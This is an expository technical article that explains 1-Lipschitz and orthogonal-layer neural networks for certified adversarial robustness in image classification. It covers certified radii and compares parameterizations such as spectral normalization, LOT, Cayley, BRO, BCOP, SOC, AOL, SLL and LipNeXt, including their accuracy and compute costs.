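# The accuracy gap of 1-Lipschitz and orthogonal-layer networks on image classification

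## What is a 1-Lipschitz classifier, and what does it guarantee?

A 1-Lipschitz neural network is a network whose output never moves by a greater distance than its input does. When it classifies an image, a single run is enough to prove that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the predicted class, a guarantee that ordinary networks lack. However, 1-Lipschitz networks, including those built from orthogonal layers (layers that preserve the length of the vectors passing through them), classify images less accurately than ordinary networks do, and researchers have offered competing explanations.

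Interest in such proofs goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every sample and every network they studied, from small digit classifiers to AlexNet, a network for the thousand-class ImageNet dataset. The changes were hard to see, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. Random changes rarely produce such examples. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while optimized changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

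Testing a network against known attacks doesn't show that it is robust, because someone may find a better attack. Researchers broke many of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018 soon after the acceptances were announced (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018, *Lipschitz-Margin Training*). A proof that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image would also rule out future attacks on that image within that distance.

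### The Lipschitz constant

Write F(x) for the list of scores that a network computes from an image x, one score per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for Euclidean length, also called the ℓ2 norm: the square root of the sum of the squared entries. L is thus the largest factor by which the network can magnify the distance between two inputs, and a 1-Lipschitz network has L ≤ 1 by construction. Strictly speaking the property belongs to the scores. The predicted label jumps abruptly at the boundary between two classes, so no classifier worth having is Lipschitz in its labels, and "1-Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier with 1-Lipschitz scores.

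A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector. The fixed vector cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on W. The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a particular set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, equals the layer's Lipschitz constant. In an orthogonal matrix (a square matrix with WᵀW = I), every singular value is 1, so the layer rotates or reflects its input and preserves all lengths. A layer that reduces the number of dimensions cannot preserve all lengths. The last layer of an image classifier is an example, since it turns thousands of numbers into ten or a thousand scores. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that a wide matrix (one with more columns than rows)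 whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1 still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but sends some directions to zero.

A network applies its layers in sequence, so their magnifications multiply. If one layer can double a distance and the next can triple it, the pair can magnify it at most sixfold. The product of all the layers' constants, called the product bound, is an upper bound on L for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues computed a bound for each of AlexNet's eight weight layers, from 2.75 for the first to 11 for the fifth. Their product is about 790,000. The true constant may be far smaller, since the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one that the next layer stretches most, and a large bound does not mean that adversarial examples exist. But a product bound this large is too loose to give a useful guarantee. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so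 does the whole network, however deep it is. Nearly all 1-Lipschitz networks rely on this fact, and they differ mainly in how they keep each layer's constant to at most 1. The usual activation functions, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), already have a constant of at most 1.

### From the constant to a certificate

Suppose the network assigns image x to class y, whose score exceeds the next highest by M. When y is the correct class, M is the margin. Now suppose that adding a perturbation δ to the image lowers the score of y by a and raises the score of another class j by b. The prediction can switch to j only if these changes close the gap between the two scores, which requires a + b ≥ M.

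The Lipschitz property limits how far the whole list of scores can move, and so it limits these two entries as well: √(a² + b²) ≤ L·‖δ‖. For a given value of √(a² + b²), the sum a + b is largest when a = b, that is, when the two scores meet halfway, and it then equals √2 · √(a² + b²). Putting the pieces together, a switch requires M ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

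‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this form of the result. The √2 appears because the Lipschitz bound limits the Euclidean norm of the change in the two scores to L·‖δ‖, so their difference can change by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. Bounding each score separately would allow each to change by L·‖δ‖, making the denominator 2L and the radius about 29% smaller. The factor depends on the norm, and the 2019 paper *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* gives it as 2^((p−1)/p) for the ℓp norm, which is √2 at p = 2.

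With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. That is enough to certify the image at a radius of 72/255 (0.282) but not at 108/255 (0.424). A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of about 0.2 to certify an image at 36/255, about 0.4 at 72/255 and about 0.6 at 108/255.

This is the largest radius that L and the margin alone can guarantee. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows that some function with the same constant and margin changes its prediction at exactly this distance. Proving a larger radius requires further knowledge of the network, such as the weights of its last layer.

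The certified radius depends on the margin M and the Lipschitz constant L only through their ratio. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both M and L by ten, so the radius does not change. Similarly, dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant, if that constant is finite, makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. The margins usually become tiny, however, so the certified radii are too small to be useful. The condition L ≤ 1 therefore does not by itself reduce accuracy. The difficulty is classifying accurately with margins that are large relative to L.

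### How small the usual radii are

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one grey level becomes 1/255. The most common radius is 36/255, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) also uses it. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each value by 36/√3072, or about 0.65 grey levels, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. On an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, a perturbation of the same length changes each value by about 0.09 grey levels.

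An attacker may also concentrate the change. A radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 grey levels in a single colour value, or of one grey level in each of 1,296 values. Even 108/255, a large radius for this field, allows just under two grey levels per value on CIFAR-10 if the change is spread evenly. People would hardly notice any of these changes when spread out, so certified accuracy at 36/255 is a mild requirement, which makes low scores on it more striking.

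Ordinary networks can fail well inside that distance. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For a ResNet-56, an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin is 10.2 at the image itself but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, half of 36/255. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radius is about 0.24, which by the formula above corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The ResNet's larger margin gives less protection because it falls much faster, by an average of about 146 per unit of distance before it reaches zero, while the 1-Lipschitz network's margin can fall by at most 1.41 per unit. The ResNet's prediction actually breaks at 0.07, whereas the 1-Lipschitz network's prediction may well hold beyond 0.24.

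### What the certificate covers

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network misclassifies an image, the certificate guarantees that the prediction stays wrong throughout the radius. A network that returned the same scores for every image would be perfectly stable but useless as a classifier.

Researchers report two accuracy figures for these classifiers. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified robust accuracy, or CRA, is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some stated size. CRA cannot exceed clean accuracy, and it never rises as the stated radius grows. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within the radius. Computing true robust accuracy for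 a general network is NP-hard.

The guarantee also depends on L being an upper bound, and software can get this wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. A bug in an earlier certifier then caused it to compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. The certifier reported 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correct and certified at a radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of them. Power iteration, a popular way to estimate the spectral norm, carries a subtler risk. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early can understate L and overstate the radius.

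The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, which can make a certificate false. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for such false certificates. In three normally trained networks running in standard 32-bit arithmetic, he found them only at radii between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and he found none when he searched ordinary test images at the usual radii. However, after he planted huge, mutually cancelling constants in the last layers of a CIFAR-10 network, 370 of its certified images (7.9%) had a counterexample within a radius of 0.141. Rounding is therefore no reason to distrust published CRA figures for networks that nobody has tampered with, provided the bound on L is sound.

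### Other defences, and where the idea came from

Adversarial training, the standard empirical defence, trains the network to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. This makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. Formal verification takes a trained network and one image and uses a solver to check whether any change within the radius alters the prediction. For ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-complete, so practical tools often solve a looser version. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote. It works with any base network, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and can require around 100,000 noisy copies per image, according to Zhang and colleagues. A 1-Lipschitz network provides a deterministic certificate in one pass.

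Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in deep networks, multiplied the layers' Lipschitz constants together and suggested penalizing them during training, but ran no experiment. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) turned the suggestion into a method by nudging each weight matrix, after every training step, towards having perpendicular rows of equal length. Their network reached 96.28% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.63% for an ordinary one, and resisted attacks somewhat better. It showed no accuracy gap, but it came without certificates, and the evidence for its robustness came entirely from attacks, mostly a simple one-step method.

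When Tsuzuku and colleagues tried a stronger attack on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the benefit disappeared. At a distance of 0.5, the Parseval network kept 17.92% accuracy and an ordinary network kept 20.98%. They attribute this partly to batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers and cancels the constraint on the weights. Their method, Lipschitz-margin training, includes those rescalings when it bounds L. It adds √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the desired radius, so the network gets a low loss only if its margin is large enough to cover c. Later designs fix L at 1 instead of estimating it during training.

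On a small network for 28 × 28 greyscale digits, the method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The lower radius covers a change of one grey level in about nine pixels. The higher one rules out any single-pixel attack, even a change from black to white, for more than half of the test images. On SVHN, which has harder images, the 16-layer network kept 55.11% accuracy under the same attack at 0.5, but its median certified radius was only about 0.029, and its clean accuracy was 96.38%, compared with 98.31% for the ordinary network. Tsuzuku and colleagues raised the median above 0.08 by modifying the architecture and requiring a larger margin, but that was still little more than half of 36/255, and clean accuracy fell to 86%.

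## How are linear and convolutional layers kept from amplifying changes?

Every layer of a 1-Lipschitz network must have a spectral norm of at most 1, but ordinary training tends to make the weights grow because larger weights give larger score differences, which lower the loss. Brau and colleagues group the designs by how they constrain the weights. Some add a penalty to the loss, some use a formula that converts unconstrained parameters into weights that meet the limit, and others use an optimizer that searches only among such weights.

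Keeping a layer's largest singular value at 1 is relatively easy, but the designs differ in how much they shrink the other singular values. This directly affects accuracy. Once a layer has shrunk the difference between two images, later layers cannot enlarge it because they are also 1-Lipschitz.

### Dividing by the norm, or making the matrix orthogonal

The simplest method, spectral normalization, divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm so that its largest singular value becomes 1. For example, the matrix diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second. Its spectral norm is 2, and dividing by 2 gives diag(1, 0.25), which leaves the first coordinate unchanged but shrinks the second to a quarter of its size. Ten such layers in a row shrink the second coordinate by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. If two classes differ mainly in that coordinate, almost none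 of the difference reaches the scores, and the network has almost no margin to certify.

The same shrinking hinders learning. Training computes how each weight affects the loss by passing a gradient backwards through the network and multiplying it by the transpose Wᵀ at every layer. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so ten layers of diag(1, 0.25) also shrink the second coordinate of the gradient a millionfold, and the early layers learn almost nothing from that coordinate. An orthogonal matrix prevents shrinking in both directions. Since WWᵀ = I, a gradient g keeps its length: ‖Wᵀg‖² = gᵀWWᵀg = ‖g‖². This property is called gradient norm preservation. The activations between the linear layers also need it, so these networks rarely use ReLU.

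Real layers have much the same problem as ten copies of one diagonal matrix. As Prach and Lampert point out in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022), successive layers rarely stretch the same directions the most, so almost every change to the input shrinks as it passes through several normalized layers.

A layer that changes the number of dimensions can't preserve the lengths of all inputs and all gradients. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must drop some directions of the input, but it preserves the gradient's length if its rows are perpendicular and have length 1 (WWᵀ = I). A layer with more outputs than inputs can instead have perpendicular columns of length 1, which preserve the input's length but may shrink the gradient. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues,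 2025) obtains both kinds of layer by cutting the surplus rows or columns from a square orthogonal matrix.

Spectral normalization also needs to know the norm, and an exact computation at every training step costs too much. Power iteration gives an estimate. It starts from a random vector v of length 1 and repeats two steps:

u = Wv / ‖Wv‖, then v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖.

Each round multiplies v's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The direction with the largest singular value soon dominates, and ‖Wv‖ approaches the spectral norm from below. For W = diag(2, 0.5) and a starting v with equal coordinates, the estimate rises from 1.458 to 1.996 after one round. Weights change little between training steps, so software can reuse v from the previous step and run just one round per step.

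### A penalty in the loss

Parseval networks, the 2017 design of Cisse and colleagues, rely on the penalty

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the bars here stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when W has perpendicular columns of length 1. Its gradient is 2βW(WᵀW − I), so one gradient step with a step size of ½ and β = ½ turns W into

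W · (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Brau and colleagues note that this is also one step of the Björck iteration, a 1971 numerical method for finding the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. Parseval's penalty therefore only approximates the result of the full iteration.

The Björck iteration keeps the singular directions unchanged and maps each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. Starting from diag(1, 0.25), the 1 stays fixed, while the 0.25 grows to 0.37, 0.53, 0.72, 0.89 and 0.98, and reaches 0.9996 at the sixth step. If the starting matrix has a norm of at most 1, no singular value ever exceeds 1, so stopping early leaves a layer that shrinks some directions slightly but amplifies none. A truncated iteration from such a matrix is therefore safe for certificates.

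A penalty in the loss does not guarantee orthogonal weights. The classification loss pulls the weights away from orthogonality at every training step, and iterating to convergence after each step would take too much computation, so the weights end up close to orthogonal but not exactly so. A certificate therefore still requires a bound on each layer's norm. LiResNet, a residual network that later designs use as a baseline, estimates each block's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and adds a loss term that penalizes the product of these estimates (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026, *LipNeXt*).

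### Formulas for dense layers

Most designs constrain the weights without changing the loss. The optimizer trains an unconstrained matrix θ, and a fixed formula computes the network's weights W from θ. Every θ gives permitted weights, so any optimizer works, but each training step must evaluate the formula and pass gradients back through it. Because θ no longer changes after training, a dense layer (one in which every output depends on every input) can store W and run as fast as an ordinary dense layer.

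The Björck iteration can itself serve as the formula. The *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024) reports that 3 iterations are often enough during training, with more, such as 15, at inference. Layer-wise orthogonal training, which *LOT* (2022) introduced, aims at the same matrix with the closed formula

W = θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2).

For θ = diag(2, 0.5), θᵀθ is diag(4, 0.25), its inverse square root is diag(0.5, 2), and W is the identity. This formula keeps the second coordinate at its full size, whereas spectral normalization shrank it to a quarter. Another iteration, Newton's method, computes the inverse square root. It starts with Y = θᵀθ and Z = I and repeatedly replaces Y with ½Y(3I − ZY) and Z with ½(3I − ZY)Z, using the old values of both, until Z approaches the inverse square root.

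Lai and colleagues found that the method loses orthogonality when θ is ill-conditioned, meaning some of its singular values are far smaller than others. This happened even in 64-bit arithmetic, and starting training from a common random initialization instead of the identity was enough to cause it.

The Cholesky design avoids iteration. It factors θᵀθ into LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal, and sets W = θ(Lᵀ)⁻¹. Then WᵀW = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I. This W is a different orthogonal matrix from LOT's, and the factorization takes less computation than a matrix square root.

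Two further formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley transform takes

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

and the matrix exponential takes

W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The matrix exponential and the Cayley transform both turn a skew-symmetric matrix A into an orthogonal one. In two dimensions, A has one free number, a. The exponential rotates the plane by a radians, while the Cayley transform rotates it by 2·arctan(a), which can approach but never reach a half turn. Neither formula can produce a reflection. The Cayley transform needs one matrix inverse, while the exponential needs a matrix multiplication for each term kept in its power series.

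Mirror images are all that the block reflector of Lai and colleagues (BRO) produces. Its formula is

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a free matrix with m rows and n columns. The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of V span. Subtracting the projection twice flips the vector's part inside that space and leaves the rest alone, so no length changes. The formula needs no iteration, and the matrix to invert is only n × n. Lai and colleagues set n to a half, a quarter or an eighth of m. With n = m the flip would cover the whole space, W would equal −I whatever the value of V, and there would be nothing to train.

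A single block reflector is always symmetric, so it can't represent some orthogonal matrices, such as a quarter turn of the plane. But a product of two reflections can be a rotation, and Lai and colleagues found that deep networks of BRO layers were competitive with SOC and LOT networks.

### Why convolutions are harder

Image classifiers consist mainly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, over the image and computes each output pixel from the k × k window of input pixels beneath it. Each pixel has several numbers, called channels. The input has three channels, one for each colour, and deeper layers often have hundreds, which represent learned features.

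A convolution is linear, so it can be written as a matrix. With 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image, that matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. Its four billion entries all come from the 36,864 numbers in a 3 × 3 kernel. Inverting or factoring such a matrix at every training step is impractical. Even if it were practical, LOT's formula would generally return a convolution whose kernel is as large as the image.

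Reshaping the kernel into a matrix and orthogonalizing only that matrix isn't enough either, because neighbouring windows overlap. For example, a one-dimensional kernel with the two weights 1/√2 and 1/√2 has length 1, yet it turns a constant signal of ones into a constant signal of √2, an amplification of 41%. With a k × k kernel, each pixel falls into as many as k² windows, so the layer may stretch lengths by up to a factor of k. Dividing by k prevents this amplification but brings back the shrinkage that orthogonality was meant to prevent. This method takes little compute and is known as reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO).

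### Orthogonal convolutions from small pieces

Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP), from the 2019 paper *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, builds a large orthogonal kernel out of tiny ones. Its basic piece covers two neighbouring pixels and uses a projector N, a symmetric matrix with N² = N. The piece computes

yᵢ = N·xᵢ + (I − N)·xᵢ₊₁.

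The two terms are perpendicular because N(I − N) = 0, so the squared length of yᵢ is the sum of their squared lengths. With circular padding, which treats the image's opposite edges as joined, each pixel contributes its N part to one output and the remaining part to another. Summing the squared lengths over all pixels therefore counts each part exactly once, so the output has the same total length as the input.

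Applying one such piece after another gives a wider kernel that is still orthogonal. For a k × k kernel, BCOP composes k − 1 horizontal pieces, k − 1 vertical pieces and one orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels at each pixel, so a 3 × 3 kernel takes five pieces. BCOP orthogonalizes each piece separately with the Björck iteration. The result is an ordinary kernel that any software library can run. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) note in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* that BCOP has too few parameters to represent every orthogonal convolution.

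Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses the exponential instead. It subtracts from the kernel its own mirror image, with input and output channels swapped, and so obtains a convolution A whose huge matrix is skew-symmetric. The layer then computes

x + A⋆x + ½·A⋆A⋆x + ⅙·A⋆A⋆A⋆x + …,

where the star stands for convolution. The series never requires the huge matrix itself, since each term needs only one more convolution of the term before. But the software must cut the series off somewhere. If A has a spectral norm of at most 1, stopping after the fifth power leaves an error of up to about 0.0016, and this error can push the layer's norm above 1. Lai and colleagues cite earlier work that warned of such violations.

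SOC also remains computationally demanding after training. Each term in its series widens the region of the image that affects an output pixel, so no kernel of the original size can replace the whole series. Implementations therefore recompute the series for each image, whereas *LOT* runs its Newton iteration once and stores the result.

### Orthogonal convolutions by frequency

*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) breaks up the huge matrix in another way, using the discrete Fourier transform. This transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, one for each frequency, and preserves lengths after scaling. A convolution with circular padding doesn't mix frequencies, so at each one it just multiplies the c channel values by a c × c complex matrix. The whole convolution is orthogonal if each of these small matrices is, so any of the dense formulas will work.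 The layer transforms the image and the kernel, applies the formula to the kernel's matrix at each frequency, multiplies the image's channel values by the result, and transforms the product back. LOT and BRO convolutions also use this Fourier approach.

The number of small matrices grows with the size of the image. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 frequencies and a 224 × 224 image has 50,176, although software can compute only about half of them because of a symmetry in real-valued images. An ordinary kernel storing the result would be as large as the image, so the layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse even at inference.

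Circular padding mixes pixels on the left edge of the image with pixels on the right. LOT and BRO reduce this mixing by surrounding the image with zeros before the convolution and trimming the border afterwards. Trimming can slightly shrink a change but can't amplify it, so the certificate still holds.

### What adaptive orthogonal convolution adds

Practical networks also need strided convolutions, which shrink the image by computing an output only at every s-th position in each direction. Most orthogonal designs imitate them by stacking each s × s patch of pixels into s² times as many channels and then applying an orthogonal convolution with stride 1. The compute needed to orthogonalize a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so this stacking multiplies it by s⁶, or 64 for a stride of 2.

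The adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) of Boissin and colleagues supports stride directly by combining BCOP with RKO. They prove that RKO, which normally fails because windows overlap, gives an exactly orthogonal convolution when the stride equals the kernel size, since the windows then don't overlap. AOC applies a BCOP kernel of size k + 1 − s, then an RKO kernel of size s with stride s, and fuses them into a single k × k kernel. For a 3 × 3 kernel with stride 2, both parts are 2 × 2.

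Composing a convolution that has perpendicular rows with one that has perpendicular columns generally gives a convolution with neither property. Boissin and colleagues therefore choose the number of channels between the two parts so that both have perpendicular rows or both have perpendicular columns. Their method also covers transposed convolutions, which enlarge images; grouped convolutions, which process sets of channels separately; and dilated convolutions, whose kernels have gaps.

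The rest of the gain comes from engineering. The original BCOP code composes its small kernels one after another in nested loops. AOC composes them in parallel pairs, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the kernel size, and Boissin and colleagues report an eightfold cut in overhead. Building the kernel takes the same time regardless of image size or batch size (the number of images in one training step). On a ResNet-34 with 224 × 224 images, training steps were 75% slower with AOC than with ordinary convolutions at a batch size of 128, but only 13% slower at 512. AOC is no more expressive than its building blocks, but it makes orthogonal convolutions practical in architectures where they previously weren't.

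### Designs that only bound the norm

Other layers guarantee a norm of at most 1 without forcing orthogonality. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert rescales the columns of θ:

W = θD^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ|.

To prove this, let M = θᵀθ. For any vector w, wᵀMw is at most the sum of |Mᵢⱼ||wᵢ||wⱼ| over all i and j. Since 2|wᵢ||wⱼ| ≤ wᵢ² + wⱼ², that sum is at most the sum of Dᵢᵢwᵢ². Setting w = D^(−1/2)x gives ‖Wx‖² ≤ ‖x‖².

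If the columns of θ are perpendicular, M is diagonal and the bound is exact. For diag(2, 0.5), AOL returns the identity, as LOT does, using one matrix product and some additions. When the columns are not perpendicular, AOL's result is not orthogonal and shrinks some inputs. For example, AOL turns the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) into one with singular values 1 and 0.41.

Weight columns that are far from perpendicular yield a smaller range of outputs and hence a higher loss, so training moves the weights towards orthogonality even though nothing explicitly requires it. For a convolution, AOL rescales each channel by a sum computed from the kernel convolved with itself, which depends on the kernel's size but not on the image's. At inference, the rescaling factors are already included in the stored weights.

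Convex potential layers (CPL), from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), include the activation σ and add the result to the layer's own input, as residual networks do. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) generalizes them to SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), where SDP stands for semidefinite programming. Both have the form

f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b).

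CPL sets every diagonal entry of D to the squared spectral norm of θ, which it estimates by power iteration. SLL computes the entries from AOL's sums, with additional trainable weights inside them. Both choices make D large enough that wᵀθᵀθw ≤ wᵀDw for every w, which is sufficient to keep the layer from amplifying changes.

To see why, let d be the difference between two inputs and s the resulting difference between the activation outputs. For ReLU, each sᵢ lies between zero and (θᵀd)ᵢ, so sᵢ² ≤ sᵢ(θᵀd)ᵢ. Expanding the squared length of d − 2θD⁻¹s gives

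‖d‖² − 4·Σ sᵢ(θᵀd)ᵢ/Dᵢᵢ + 4·‖θD⁻¹s‖².

The condition on D limits the last term to 4·Σ sᵢ²/Dᵢᵢ, which the middle term cancels or outweighs, so the difference can't grow. For a single-number input with θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·max(x, 0) = −|x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. A ReLU inside such a layer therefore doesn't have to block the gradient of every negative input, as ReLU does on its own.

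The same condition covers the linear designs, because any D that satisfies it makes the matrix θD^(−1/2) 1-Lipschitz. Spectral normalization sets every diagonal entry of D to the squared spectral norm of θ. If θ is orthogonal, D = I satisfies the condition. Hu and colleagues report that AOL, CPL and SLL layers are nearly orthogonal by the end of training, so the designs end up more alike than their formulas suggest.

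The Sandwich layer places an activation between two matrices. Up to scaling factors, it computes f(x) = Aᵀσ(Bx + b). An extended Cayley transform produces a single matrix that is split into A and B, so the two are constrained jointly. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) extends this line of work to residual blocks with several inner layers, whereas SLL allows one. The paper reports accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL, but on 121 tabular datasets rather than on images.

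### An optimizer that never leaves the orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt starts with orthogonal weight matrices and keeps them orthogonal at each update, without using a formula between θ and W. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface in the space of all matrices, much as the points at distance 1 from a centre form a sphere. An ordinary gradient step would leave this surface because it follows a straight line. For a weight matrix X with gradient G, Hu and colleagues compute the update as follows.

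1. Project the gradient, keeping only the part that runs along the surface. This part equals XS, where S = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX) is skew-symmetric.
2. Move along the surface by replacing X with X·exp(−ηS), where η sets the size of the step. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices.

They combine this with Adam, a standard optimizer that smooths and rescales gradients using running averages of past ones.

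SOC also uses the exponential, but applies it to the entire trained parameter, which can be large. Here the exponent A is a single update, and large models train with small steps, so a few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues stop at A² if the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, at A³ if it is below 0.25 and at A⁴ if it is below 1. They compute the full exponential only for larger steps. The extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update.

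Truncation leaves an error. In the most common case, Q = I + A + ½A², which gives QᵀQ = I + ¼A⁴. Since A⁴ has no negative eigenvalues, Q can stretch vectors but never shrink them. A step with a norm below 0.05 stretches them by less than one part in a million, but many such steps would eventually break the 1-Lipschitz guarantee. Hu and colleagues therefore compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training images) and replace X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. The decomposition is slow, but running it only once per epoch keeps the added time acceptable.

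LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, which steadies training by regularly averaging the current weights with those from several steps earlier. A plain average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal (the average of I and −I is zero). LipNeXt instead adds up the exponents of the recent updates, halves the sum and applies it to the earlier weights.

Returning to exact orthogonality and using Lookahead each improve accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters reached a CRA of 73.2% at 36/255, compared with 72.3% without the return to exact orthogonality and 72.4% without Lookahead. The return to exact orthogonality would be worthwhile even without the accuracy gain, because it supports the guarantee.

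The gain in speed is larger. On one machine with eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch of ImageNet, while BRONet, a network of BRO layers with 86 million parameters, took 10.5. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains in bfloat16, a fast 16-bit number format. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in that format, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which common training software supports poorly at low precision. Brau and colleagues caution that at reduced precision, whether the Lipschitz constant holds depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

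The method works only on square matrices, and nobody has found an equivalent update for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions and moves information between pixels by shifting some channels sideways, up or down.

### What the designs cost

Lai and colleagues count multiplications for the designs that work by frequency, using the notation of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2023). With b images per batch, s × s pixels and c channels, applying the layer takes about b·s²·c² multiplications, and building its matrices with the Cayley transform takes about s²·c³. Building therefore takes about c/b times as many multiplications as applying, which is more whenever the layer has more channels than the batch has images. Compared with the Cayley transform, LOT multiplies the building count by four times the number of Newton steps, while BRO reduces it in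 proportion to the rank n of its reflections.

Memory can be the tighter limit. When Lai and colleagues tried different convolutions in the same network, they could keep all 12 main layers with BRO, but only 6 with Cayley and 2 with LOT. Any accuracy comparison between such networks therefore partly reflects how many layers fit in memory.

Designs that produce an ordinary kernel tend to run faster at inference than designs that don't. *LipKernel* (2024) timed layers with random weights at various image sizes and channel counts. Its own layers, which have an ordinary kernel, took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds. Cayley and Sandwich layers in the frequency domain took from about 10 milliseconds to more than 10 seconds.

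In the table below, multiples such as 4.3× give running time relative to ordinary convolutions. Boissin and colleagues measured them on a ResNet-34 with a batch size of 128. D is AOL's diagonal matrix, and "by frequency" refers to the convolutional version.

| Design | Formula | Exactly orthogonal? | Cost in training | Cost at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parseval | penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² | No, only close | A few matrix products per step | None |
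| Spectral normalization | θ/‖θ‖ | No | One round of power iteration per step | None |
| BCOP | 2k − 1 small orthogonal kernels, composed | Yes, if the Björck iteration converges | 2.9× | 1.25× |
| SOC | exp(θ − θᵀ) as a truncated series | Up to truncation error | 4.9× | 8.6×, series recomputed for each image |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ by frequency, A = θ − θᵀ | Yes | 4.3× | 4.9× |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) by frequency | Yes, if Newton's method converges | Several Newton steps per frequency, high memory use | Fourier transforms |
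| Cholesky | θ(Lᵀ)⁻¹ with θᵀθ = LLᵀ | Yes | One factorization per matrix | None for dense layers |
| BRO | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ by frequency | Yes | One small inverse per frequency | Fourier transforms |
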